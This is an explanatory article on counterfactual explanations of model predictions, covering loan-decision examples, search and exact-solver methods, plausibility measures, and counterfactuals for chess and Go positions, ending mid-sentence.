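# Counterfactual explanations of model predictions, and what they reveal about learned concepts

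## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is a learned concept?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a model's input that would have changed its prediction. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that it would have granted the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. This explanation describes an imaginary applicant who differs from the real one only in income and whose application the same model would approve, but it doesn't describe how the model works.

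Counterfactual explanations began as a proposal for protecting people who face automated decisions. Researchers have since applied them to images, text and board game positions, partly hoping to find out what general concepts a model has learned in training. This use is more ambitious, and it is not obvious that the method suits it.

### Models, boundaries and distances

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. Instead of writing the function by hand, engineers usually have a computer adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples. The output for a given input is called the model's prediction, even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph "cat".

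Suppose the bank uses a simple model that subtracts half of an applicant's debts from their income and outputs "grant" if at least $30,000 remains. An applicant with an income of $32,000 and debts of $14,000 is left with $25,000, so the output is a refusal. If we plot every possible applicant as a point, with income on one axis and debts on the other, a straight line separates the refusals from the grants. This line is the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the output switches. Real models have more inputs, and their boundaries curve.

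A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, as close to the original as possible, that gets a different output from the model. It is valid if the output changes as requested. If a $5,000 raise achieves this but a $4,000 raise does not, only the $5,000 raise is valid. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines validity this way for a single person, and for a whole dataset as the share of people for whom a method reaches the desired outcome. For models that return a number, such as a risk score, instead of a decision, *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, measures the average gap between the requested and obtained scores.

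Which counterfactual is "as close as possible" depends on how we choose to measure the size of a change, so the same model and applicant can yield different explanations. The applicant could also reach the line by paying off $10,000 of debt. If distance is the total number of dollars changed, the $5,000 raise is the closest counterfactual. If it is straight-line distance on the sheet of paper, the closest is $4,000 more income and $2,000 less debt. If it is the number of entries changed on the form, the raise and the repayment are equally close, since each changes one entry.

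Researchers use all of these measures. *CEL* uses straight-line distance for numerical inputs and separately records the fraction of entries that a method changed. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), some methods try to change as few entries as possible, while others allow many changes as long as the total change is small. *CEL* also scores plausibility, meaning how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. Without a check like this, a method could suggest that a 19-year-old applicant needs thirty years of employment, which is impossible at that age.

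### The closest possible world

The philosopher David Lewis opened a 1973 book on counterfactual statements with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. According to his explanation, quoted in *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025), the claim is true if kangaroos topple over in every state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as the missing tails permit. A world in which tailless kangaroos use crutches is possible, but it differs too much from ours to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, arrived at this analysis at about the same time, and that a version of it was in print by 1964.

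The analysis accounts for two peculiarities of such statements, and the bank's letter has both. One is that adding to the "if" part can make a true statement false. For example, this match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Likewise, the letter holds only if everything else stays the same, so the applicant can't infer that $5,000 more income together with $20,000 more debt would have secured the loan.

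If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that the facts alone could settle such questions, without regard to the speaker's purposes. Lewis concluded that context also helps determine which similarities count. The designer of a counterfactual method has to decide this in advance, by choosing a formula for distance.

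Lewis starts from the "if" part and asks what would follow, while someone looking for a counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome, here a granted loan, and searches for the nearest "if" part that leads to it.

### Explanations for people who face automated decisions

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) turned this idea into a proposal for explaining automated decisions. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of such decisions. Wachter and colleagues suggested a standard form of explanation, which states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed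 constant. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and they found it by numerical search.

Their justification came from the theory of knowledge. If someone would stop believing something if a certain fact were different, that fact explains the belief, even if it isn't a good reason for it. Their example is a person who thinks someone is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. Similarly, the bank's letter describes what the model's output depends on, but doesn't show whether people with higher incomes repay their loans more often.

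Wachter and colleagues gave explanations three aims, all seen from the side of the person affected:

- to understand why the decision came out as it did
- to have grounds for contesting it
- to know what to change in order to get a different result in future

The loan letter serves the second aim if, say, the bank has recorded an income of $32,000 for someone who earns $38,000. The applicant now knows which entry to dispute without checking every item the bank holds. The third aim is harder to meet. A person who raises their income by changing career also changes other things the model may use, such as time in the current job. The closest counterfactual may also require a change that nobody can make. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and doubted that the single closest one would always help most.

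Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals attractive because, they argued, none of the three aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. A modern neural network may contain millions of interacting variables, which no layperson could be expected to follow, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. A counterfactual avoids both difficulties. But Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that counterfactuals may be insufficient in themselves where it is important to understand how a system functions. Anyone who uses them to discover what a model has learned is therefore seeking the kind of account that the original proposal deliberately left out.

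Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, but in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union found in it "a genuine right to an explanation". The case concerned an Austrian woman who failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that handing over the algorithm would not satisfy the duty to explain, because a complex formula is neither concise nor intelligible. It added that the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

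The word "counterfactual" has a second technical meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that in research on causality, a counterfactual query is a question about what would have happened if someone had intervened on one variable, given what actually happened. Answering it requires a causal model of how the variables affect one another. The bank doesn't need such a model to write its letter, because the letter describes only how the output changes when someone edits the form.

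### One case and the whole model

The letter is a local explanation because it explains a single prediction, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* observes that most work on counterfactuals has been about local explanations.

Attribution, another common kind of local explanation, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. An attribution for the refused loan might give income the highest score and debts the next highest. The applicant would learn that both counted, but not whether a raise alone would have been enough. They could learn that from the counterfactual, but little else about the decision.

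A counterfactual explanation can leave out a factor that affects the model's output, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data that tends to produce models biased against Black students. For each of five students, they computed the smallest change to the inputs that would make the predicted grade exactly average. For the three white students, only the exam score had to change, in one case from 39 to 34. For the two Black students, the counterfactual changed the exam score and also changed their race to white. The network's output therefore depended on race, but the white students couldn't have learned this from their own explanations. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race,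 but that the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### What it means for a model to have learned a concept

A concept is a general property that many different inputs share. Bjøru and colleagues describe it as a high-level characteristic of the data whose meaning a human defines. The entries on a loan form are already meaningful to people, but a chess network typically receives little more than a record of which piece stands on which square. That record has no entry for "the king is in check", a property shared by a vast number of positions that may have no occupied square in common.

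Networks can nevertheless learn to use such properties without anyone specifying them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained only to label photographs. It developed internal representations of windows, wheels and car bodies, and used them to detect cars.

Researchers often study two kinds of network in chess and Go. A policy network maps a position to a probability for each possible move, and a value network maps a position to the expected result of the game. Saying that a policy network has learned the concept of check could mean any of three things.

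The claim may be about behaviour, meaning that the network's outputs follow the concept across inputs. For example, whenever the king is in check, the network puts nearly all the probability on moves that deal with the check, whichever piece is giving it and wherever the king stands. An observer with enough positions can test this without looking inside the network.

It may instead be about encoding. For each input, a network's inner layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, which may contain the information that the king is in check. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small model trained to predict from the activations whether the concept is present. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself.

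The claim may instead be that the network uses that encoding, meaning that its outputs causally depend on it. To test this, a researcher changes the activations so that the probe outputs "no check" while the board stays the same, then sees whether the move probabilities shift accordingly.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. It would behave perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. They also argue that finding a concept encoded in the activations is not evidence that the network learned anything if an equally simple probe can read the concept from the raw input.

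A system can also encode information without using it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes the information an internal state carries from the format of that information and from the state's effect on behaviour. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much further processing. Other states may hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on what the system does. Li and colleagues mention an unresolved case, in which a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews contained a single neuron that tracked very accurately whether the review was favourable. Later work questioned the neuron's role in the network's predictions, with unclear results.

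Some philosophers would settle what an internal state represents by looking at how the system uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, a state's causal role captures what it represents. It adds that these states are generally not individual neurons, or even sets of them, so a researcher may have to look for a concept in a pattern spread across many neurons.

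A counterfactual explanation compares a model's outputs for two inputs, without examining its activations. It is therefore direct evidence only about the model's behaviour, and about one small piece of that behaviour. Suppose a rook is giving check, and a chess policy network's preferred move changes when a researcher removes the rook. The network may have responded to the end of the check, the loss of a rook, or the newly empty square. The pair of positions fits all three accounts, so it can't show on its own which concept is behind the prediction.

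## How is the smallest change found for numerical inputs?

Suppose a bank scores applicants as 2 × income − debt − 6, with both amounts in units of $10,000, and grants a loan when the score is at least 0. This is the earlier rule, that income minus half of debts must be at least $30,000, rewritten as a score. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 scores −2, so the bank refuses the loan. School geometry is enough to find the closest point that would get a loan when there are two inputs and a straight decision boundary, but a computer has to search for it when there are dozens of inputs and a curved boundary.

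### Searching with the model held fixed

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a minimisation problem. Let f be the model, x the original input, x′ the changed input and y′ the desired output. The computer looks for the x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the output misses the target, and the second is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

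Training a network works in much the same way, with the roles swapped. In training, the examples stay fixed while the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers. In the search, the model stays fixed while the computer adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues found that any program able to train the model could also run the search, which goes as follows:

1. Start from a random x′ and a small λ.
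2. Work out how a slight change to each feature would affect the total, move all the features a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until it stops falling.
3. Check the output. If it is still too far from the target, raise λ and minimise again.
4. Repeat the whole procedure from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The loan applicant shows why λ has to rise. Suppose the target score is 0 and d is the square of the straight-line distance. With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at $2,700 more income and $1,300 less debt, which only raises the score to −1.33. With λ = 1 the score reaches −0.33, and with λ = 10 it reaches −0.04. As λ grows, the answer approaches $8,000 more income and $4,000 less debt, which is exactly on the boundary. It gets closer without ever reaching the boundary, so the designer has to decide how large a gap to accept. Starting with a very large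 λ would be risky in a curved model, because distance would then hardly count and the search could settle on a remote input that gives the right output.

The random restarts are needed because the total can have several low points, and a search that only moves downhill stops at the first one it reaches. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering the other low points as alternative explanations.

### One applicant, three answers

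Under straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the closest counterfactual raises income by 0.8 and lowers debt by 0.4. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the closest counterfactual raises income by 1, or $10,000, and leaves debt unchanged. This is the smallest change that gains 2 points, because each unit of extra income adds 2 points to the score and each unit of repaid debt adds only 1.

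If income changes count three times as much as debt changes, the $10,000 raise has a distance of 3 and paying off the whole $20,000 of debt has a distance of 2, so the closest counterfactual changes only the debt. The same model and applicant therefore have three explanations, each correct for its own distance measure, and two of them leave out an input that the score depends on.

A weight of 3 on income can follow from the way Wachter and colleagues scaled their distances. They divided the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature varies in the data, then added up the results. If debts vary three times as widely as incomes, a given change in income counts three times as much as the same change in debt. Their preferred measure of spread was the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values for a feature and that feature's median. A few extreme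 values, such as billionaires' incomes, barely affect it.

Wachter and colleagues tested the search on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.9 and an exam score of 36, and the network predicted a first-year result slightly above average. They searched for the closest student with an exactly average prediction. Without scaling, the search cut the grade average to 1.2 and *raised* the exam score to 38.2. The drastic change in grades counted as small because grade averages span only a few points, while exam scores span dozens. When they divided each change by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of spread, the search left the grade average almost unchanged at 3.8 and lowered the exam score to 32.3.

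The same experiment exposed a problem with categories coded as numbers. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as −0.65 and 2.02. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by searching twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. This works for one yes-or-no feature, but thirty of them would need about a billion searches. Board positions raise the same problem because all their entries are discrete.

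### Proving that nothing closer exists

A downhill search can't guarantee that it has found the closest counterfactual, even with many restarts. A strong counterfactual comes with that guarantee, which means that every input closer to the original has the same output as the original. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different output, whether or not a closer one exists.

The guarantee is straightforward to get for linear models like the loan score and hard to get for deep neural networks and large tree ensembles, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

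A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 3.2, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which holds a score for each possible output. A tree ensemble adds up the scores from many trees. Its output is constant within each region of inputs and jumps at the boundaries, so a slight change to the input usually has no effect and gives a downhill search no direction to follow.

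But the constant regions of a tree ensemble also make an exact search possible. The questions in the trees divide each numerical feature into intervals, and the ensemble treats all values in an interval identically, so there is a finite number of combinations to search. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) formulates the search as choosing one interval per feature and one leaf per tree, so that the leaves are consistent with the intervals and the ensemble gives the desired output. A general-purpose solver then minimises the distance from the original input. It tracks the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the distance to any counterfactual. When the best counterfactual's distance equals that bound, the solver has proved that no closer counterfactual exists.

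Methods without such a proof, known as heuristics, can return counterfactuals much farther away than the closest one. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) compared an earlier heuristic with their own exact method, OCEAN, on eight datasets. On six of them, the heuristic's counterfactuals were on average between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as the closest ones. The factor was about 10 on a dataset of credit card defaults. At that ratio, an applicant who needed $5,000 more income would be told to find $50,000. OCEAN was also faster on those six datasets, taking at most three seconds per explanation. On the other two, the heuristic found no valid counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues add that heuristics may treat people unfairly, because one person may be given a nearly minimal change and another a much larger change than necessary.

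Which solver works best depends on how the trees in the ensemble vote. In Khouna and colleagues' tests on ten datasets, a solver for purely logical problems did best when each tree cast a single vote. When trees contributed graded scores, their own method did best, with median times between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, against 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Both methods proved that the change they found was the smallest possible in more than 99% of cases within the 15-minute limit.

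Neural networks are harder, but many have a structure that an exact method can use. Their units pass on their input when it is positive and output 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function, like the loan score. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a flat-sided region, or polyhedron. *PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) uses these regions to find strong counterfactuals under straight-line distance. Its algorithm lists all the regions, cuts each one along the decision boundary, keeps the pieces with the desired output, and finds the nearest point in any of them.

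The number of regions can make this search slow. The law school network had only 40 such units in its inner layers, but these have about a trillion conceivable on-off patterns. Most of these patterns can't occur, and the algorithm avoids checking many of them. If no input turns the first unit off and the next two on, for example, it skips every longer pattern that begins this way. A faster variant searches only regions near the original input. It isn't certain to find the closest counterfactual, but it gives a lower bound on the probability of finding it. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues note in *RecourseBench* (2026), a comparison of 27 methods, that exact methods often take exponential time on deep models. For large networks, researchers therefore mostly work with weak counterfactuals.

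### When the closest answer is not the most useful

Most later methods add requirements to Wachter and colleagues' formula. Villani and colleagues trace the best known of these to a few works from 2019 and 2020.

The simplest requirement is sparsity, which means the counterfactual should change few features. Wachter and colleagues partly achieved this by summing absolute changes, as the loan example suggests. They also tried this method on a network that scored women's risk of diabetes from eight measurements. The counterfactual changed only insulin for two of the three women reported, and both insulin and glucose for the third. Villani and colleagues credit a 2019 method by Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh with making sparsity a separate aim.

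DiCE, a 2020 method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, added diversity to the search by looking for several counterfactuals at once and favoring sets whose members differ from one another. The loan applicant could then choose between the $10,000 raise and the $20,000 repayment.

Feasibility, often called actionability, means the person could make the change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu introduced it in 2019 for linear models. Parmentier and Vidal show how to write many such conditions as constraints for a solver. For example, place of birth stays fixed, age can't fall, and one yes-or-no feature can require another, as a doctorate requires a first degree. A constraint can also cap the total effort. Suppose income changes still count three times as much, but the applicant can repay at most $10,000. The smallest change is now to repay $10,000 and earn $5,000 more, which gives a fourth explanation of the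 same refusal.

Another requirement is that the counterfactual be plausible, meaning that it resembles real data. FACE, a 2020 method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, searches real examples that already have the desired output and builds a path to them through regions with many data points. Parmentier and Vidal instead used an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate than typical ones, so they required that isolating the counterfactual take enough splits on average.

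Two studies found that the closest counterfactual is often implausible. In Parmentier and Vidal's experiment, the share of closest counterfactuals that were plausible ranged from none on the credit card data to all on two other datasets. Khouna and colleagues found between 18% and 96%, depending on the dataset, with 70% on the credit card data. Both studies used isolation forests, yet their results differ so much that the exact shares don't mean much. Parmentier and Vidal explain that tree ensembles behave almost arbitrarily in regions where they had few training examples, and that a search for the smallest change makes use of any such region close to the original input.

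Ruling out implausible counterfactuals makes the changes larger. On the credit card data, the average size of the change rose from 0.03 to 0.56. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a trade-off, because a nearby but misleading target helps nobody. That seems right for an applicant, but it is less clear for someone studying the model. The plausibility constraint hides arbitrary pockets near real applicants where the prediction changes, and those pockets are part of how the model behaves.

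### Adversarial examples

Researchers who attacked image classifiers were solving almost the same problem before 2017. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, which Wachter and colleagues regard as a counterfactual.

Counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples mainly in what the changed input is for. An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, such as the model labelling a picture of a cat as a toaster. The new output for a counterfactual can be correct, because an applicant with $10,000 more income may really be a better risk. People also need to see what changed for an explanation to be useful, whereas an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. Wachter and colleagues point out that the standard attacks use distances that favour tiny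 changes to many variables over larger changes to a few.

For images, searching for the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance produces noise. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values, between 0 and 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the score would add almost 6 to it, and no viewer would notice the change. Getting the same effect from as few pixels as possible would require turning about 590 of them from black to white or the reverse. By straight-line distance, this visible change is about 16 times as large as the invisible one, so the search returns the noise.

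Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that such images lie just outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as a close one, and that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain how a model classifies images.

One remedy is to search somewhere other than among the pixels. A generative model can learn to compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and to rebuild the image from that code. The space of possible codes is the latent space. If G is the part that rebuilds images and z is a code, the search minimises

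λ · (f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z))

The computer now adjusts z instead of the pixels. G has learned to produce images like those it was trained on and can't easily produce fine-grained noise, so the search tends to change something visible, such as the shape of an ear.

This adds a second model, so the result depends on both G and the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues say the main bottleneck of such methods is the quality of the learned codes. If G never produces a certain texture, no counterfactual will contain it, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

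### How current methods compare

Several comparisons of these methods from 2025 and 2026 found that none was best overall. In *CEL*, which ran 14 methods on 18 datasets, Wachter and colleagues' original method was among those that found the closest counterfactuals, but these counterfactuals could fall where real data are rare. Two methods that model the distribution of the data gave more plausible counterfactuals, which were almost always valid. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. Run times ranged from under a second to almost eight minutes.

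*PAR* (2026) found that more plausible counterfactuals usually lie farther from the original input. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that more diverse counterfactuals tend to be less plausible, especially when features are closely linked and can't vary freely. For time series, such as heartbeat recordings, the method in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) made larger changes to the input than competing methods did. But on one standard dataset it always changed the model's output, while two competing methods did so 36% and 23% of the time.

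Plausibility, like distance, depends on how it is measured. *CEL* scored it with a statistical model of the data, and a latent-space method called C-CHVAE ranked near the top. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured how far each counterfactual lay from its five nearest training examples. On their credit dataset, with a linear model, this distance was 1.04 for C-CHVAE and 0.17 for Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no plausibility term.

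The comparison by Ahmed and colleagues also shows how much easier it is to find counterfactuals for linear models. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and explained up to 50 unfavourable predictions per model. Wachter and colleagues' method always succeeded on a linear model and took about a second in total. On a small neural network it succeeded 74% of the time and took 40 seconds. One recent method's success rate fell from 100% on the linear model to zero on the network. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used each method's published settings, but they chose a middling value themselves where a setting only trades one aim against another, as they did for the method that fell to zero. They did not tune the settings systematically, so tuning might narrow some of these gaps.

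A counterfactual can also become invalid when the bank retrains its model. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to prevent this, using one German credit dataset for the original model and a related one for its replacement. With neural networks, all of one method's counterfactuals were valid for both models, compared with between 34% and 76% for each of the other six methods.

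## What counts as a small change to a board position?

The search for a better loan application works because the computer can raise an income by one dollar and measure how the score changes. A chess piece can't move by a hundredth of a square, and a rook is either on the board or off it. Counterfactuals for board games therefore need a different definition of a small change, a different way to measure distance, and usually a different search method.

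### How a network receives a position

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, takes a position as a stack of grids called planes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes one binary plane for each piece type of each player, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Chess has six piece types and two players, which makes 12 planes of 64 entries. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) counts 21 planes for a single position, because additional planes record whose turn it is, who may still castle, and how many moves have passed.

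Putting a black rook on the empty square a8 changes one entry in the board's encoding from 0 to 1. A downhill search follows the gradient, which describes the effect of a much smaller change, such as raising that entry from 0 to 0.01. No board position corresponds to an entry of 0.01, and the slope at 0 may not predict the effect of raising the entry to 1.

Suppose a unit in the network responds to three pawns in front of the king. Let f, g and h be the input entries for these pawns, each 1 if the pawn is present and 0 if it is not, and let the unit output max(0, f + g + h − 2). The output is 1 with all three pawns and 0 with only two. With only one pawn, f + g + h − 2 is −1, so the output is 0 and stays 0 if either missing entry increases slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, and a downhill search starting here would have no direction to follow, even though adding both missing pawns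 would raise the output to 1.

Averaging two boards also fails, because the average of a board with a rook on a8 and a board with a rook on h8 contains two half-rooks. A search that allows fractional pieces can return an input that matches no position, just as Wachter and colleagues' search returned a value of −0.65 for race.

Many networks also receive earlier positions. The AlphaZero network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* takes eight positions at a time. If a researcher deletes a pawn from only the latest position, the pawn vanishes between moves in the network's input. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, point out that such a network might give different predictions for the same position depending on what came before. A changed output could then be a response to the inconsistent history, so the researcher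 has to edit the earlier positions to match.

### Four edits and how to count them

An edit can add a piece, remove one, replace one with another, or move one to a different square. The simplest distance between two positions is the number of squares whose contents differ. Adding, removing or replacing a piece gives a distance of 1, while moving one gives a distance of 2, because one square empties and another fills.

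The choice of units matters here, as it did for dollars of income and debt. If a move counts as one edit, advancing a pawn is as small a change as deleting it. If we count plane entries instead, replacing a pawn with a knight is a change of 2, because a 1 disappears from the pawn plane and appears in the knight plane.

Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so it has 12 alternative contents. The number of ways to change exactly k squares is the number of ways to choose the squares, multiplied by 12 for each one chosen:

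| Squares changed | Calculation | Changed boards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 12 | 768 |
| 2 | 2,016 × 12² | 290,304 |
| 3 | 41,664 × 12³ | 71,995,392 |
| 4 | 635,376 × 12⁴ | about 13.2 billion |

These totals include illegal positions. A network that evaluated 10,000 positions a second would take less than a tenth of a second for the first row, half a minute for the second, two hours for the third and 15 days for the fourth. In Go, each of the 361 points has two alternative contents, which gives 722 one-point changes and 259,920 two-point changes.

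### The back-rank mate

In the position below, White's pieces are in capitals and it is White's turn. White has a king on g1 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White moves the rook to e8, written Re8. This is checkmate because the rook attacks the king and Black cannot get out of check. The rook covers f8 and h8, and Black's own pawns occupy the other three squares next to the king. Players call this a back-rank mate.

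A network that always correctly outputs whether Re8 is checkmate would change its output to "no" if the pawn on f7 were removed, because the king could escape to f7. Removing the pawn on g7 or h7 would also change the output, because it would open a different escape square. So would adding a black rook on a8, which could capture the white rook on e8. Each of these four counterfactuals changes only one square, so each is a strong counterfactual.

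Many other counterfactuals are at the same distance. A black rook can be added on any of 58 empty squares, and on 22 of them it prevents the mate. On four it can capture the white rook on e8, on six it blocks the white rook's path to e8, and on f8 it shields the black king. On another four it pins the white rook, which can't leave without exposing its own king. On the last seven it puts the white king in check, and Re8 doesn't get the king out of check. Distances between boards are whole numbers, so ties like this are common, and proving that a counterfactual is the closest doesn't single out one explanation.

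Each counterfactual breaks one condition of the mate. The missing g7 pawn shows that the mate requires that square to be blocked, and the rook on a8 shows that it requires that no defender can capture on e8. Neither gives the general concept, in which a rook or queen attacks a king along its own back row, the king's own pieces block its escape, and nothing can capture the attacker or block the attack.

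A researcher can learn more by replacing a piece than by removing it. If a black knight replaces the pawn on f7, Re8 is still mate. The mate therefore requires only a black piece on f7 that blocks the king and can't stop the check, not a pawn specifically. A black bishop on f7 also blocks the king, but it could capture the rook on e8, so Re8 would no longer be mate.

### Legal, reachable and typical positions

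Many of the 768 one-square changes break the rules. Starting from the position above, 148 of them remove a king or add another, and 28 put a pawn on the first or last row, where pawns can't stand. Another 25 leave Black's king under attack when it is White's turn, which means Black has just made a forbidden move. That leaves at most 567 legal changes.

Some of the rest are illegal for reasons that aren't visible on the board. The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), calls a position illegal if no series of legal moves could have led to it. A black bishop on h8 breaks no visible rule, but it could only have got there through g7, and the pawn on g7 has never moved. Such cases may be hard to decide. Tromp reached the estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by sampling 2 million positions and finding, for each, either a game that leads to it or a proof that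 none exists.

A legal position can be reached from the start of a game, but not necessarily from the position being explained. The back-rank position with a black rook added on a8 is legal, but players can't reach it from the original position. Black has no rook left and could only gain one by promoting a pawn, which would then be missing from f7, g7 or h7.

By contrast, the players can reach the position without the g7 pawn in eight half-moves if they cooperate. Black advances the pawn to g5, White's rook captures it, and the other pieces return to their squares. The two counterfactuals are equally close on the board, even though the other one can never occur.

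Even a position that legal moves can reach may never arise between sensible players. In *Sequencing chess*, Atashpendar, Schilling and Voigtmann (2016) took pairs of positions from a database of about two million games and used simulation to look for legal moves leading from one to the other. They found a route for 85% of the pairs, most often about 18 half-moves long. But a standard chess program's evaluation changed sharply along these routes, so good players would almost certainly not follow them. A player has about 35 legal moves in the middle game, yet the number of distinct positions in the database barely grows from one half-move to the next, so real games reach only a very small fraction of the positions the rules allow.

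Typicality is the board-game version of plausibility. It matters because a network's output may be close to arbitrary on boards unlike those it trained on, such as one with four white bishops. Someone asking how to play better needs reachable counterfactuals. Legality may be enough for someone studying what the network has learned, because the network computes an output for the rook on a8 whether or not play could have put it there. An atypical position is still evidence about the network, but weaker evidence about how it handles typical positions.

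### Why nearby boards can be unlike each other

Moving the added rook from a8 to a7 restores the mate. Moving Black's whole formation to the other side, with the king on b8 and pawns on a7, b7 and c7, changes eight squares, but Re8 is still a back-rank mate. Adding the rook on a8 changes only one square, yet it removes the concept from the position.

Hammersborg and Strümke make the same point about real networks: moving a single piece usually changes the nature of a position significantly, even though the two boards may look alike. A piece's effect depends on lines, blocked squares and who can capture what, and changing one square can alter all of these.

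Other edits barely matter. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted changed Go positions that were equivalent to the originals, so that any large change in a network's output would be a mistake. They added at most two stones, but a small number of stones doesn't guarantee equivalence, so they checked it with an "examiner", the strong Go program KataGo with 800 steps of search per position. A changed position had to have the same player to move, and its estimated chance of winning had to be within 10 percentage points of the original's. If two stones were added, each also had to be "meaningless", affecting the chance of winning no more than passing would.

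This measures similarity by consequences instead of appearance. It also makes the result depend on a second model, just as it does for images when the search uses a generative model's latent space. Lan and colleagues gave 100 of their examples to three amateur players, who quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion.

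### Searching without a slope

The most direct method is exhaustive search. The computer evaluates every permitted one-square change, then every two-square change, and so on, stopping at the first distance where the output changes as requested. This proves that no smaller permitted change would work and, unlike the proofs for tree ensembles, requires no knowledge of the model's structure. The search becomes impractical after about three squares because there are too many possible edits to evaluate.

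A logic solver can help with other kinds of binary input. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) uses one to list minimal sets of inputs whose reversal flips a prediction. A set is minimal if reversing only some of its inputs does not flip the prediction, which is a weaker guarantee than being closest. Suppose reversing input A flips the prediction, and so does reversing B and C together, but reversing B or C alone does not. Then {A} and {B, C} are both minimal, but only {A} is closest.

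Lan and colleagues' search shows how much a computer can save by ruling out candidates cheaply. One game contained about 600,000 candidate positions on average, and running the examiner on all of them would have been very slow. Let V be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning and v the estimate of the network under test, with s the original position and s′ the changed one. They wanted cases where v(s′) and V(s′) differ by at least, say, 0.7, while V(s) and V(s′) differ by at most 0.1. Any such case must satisfy

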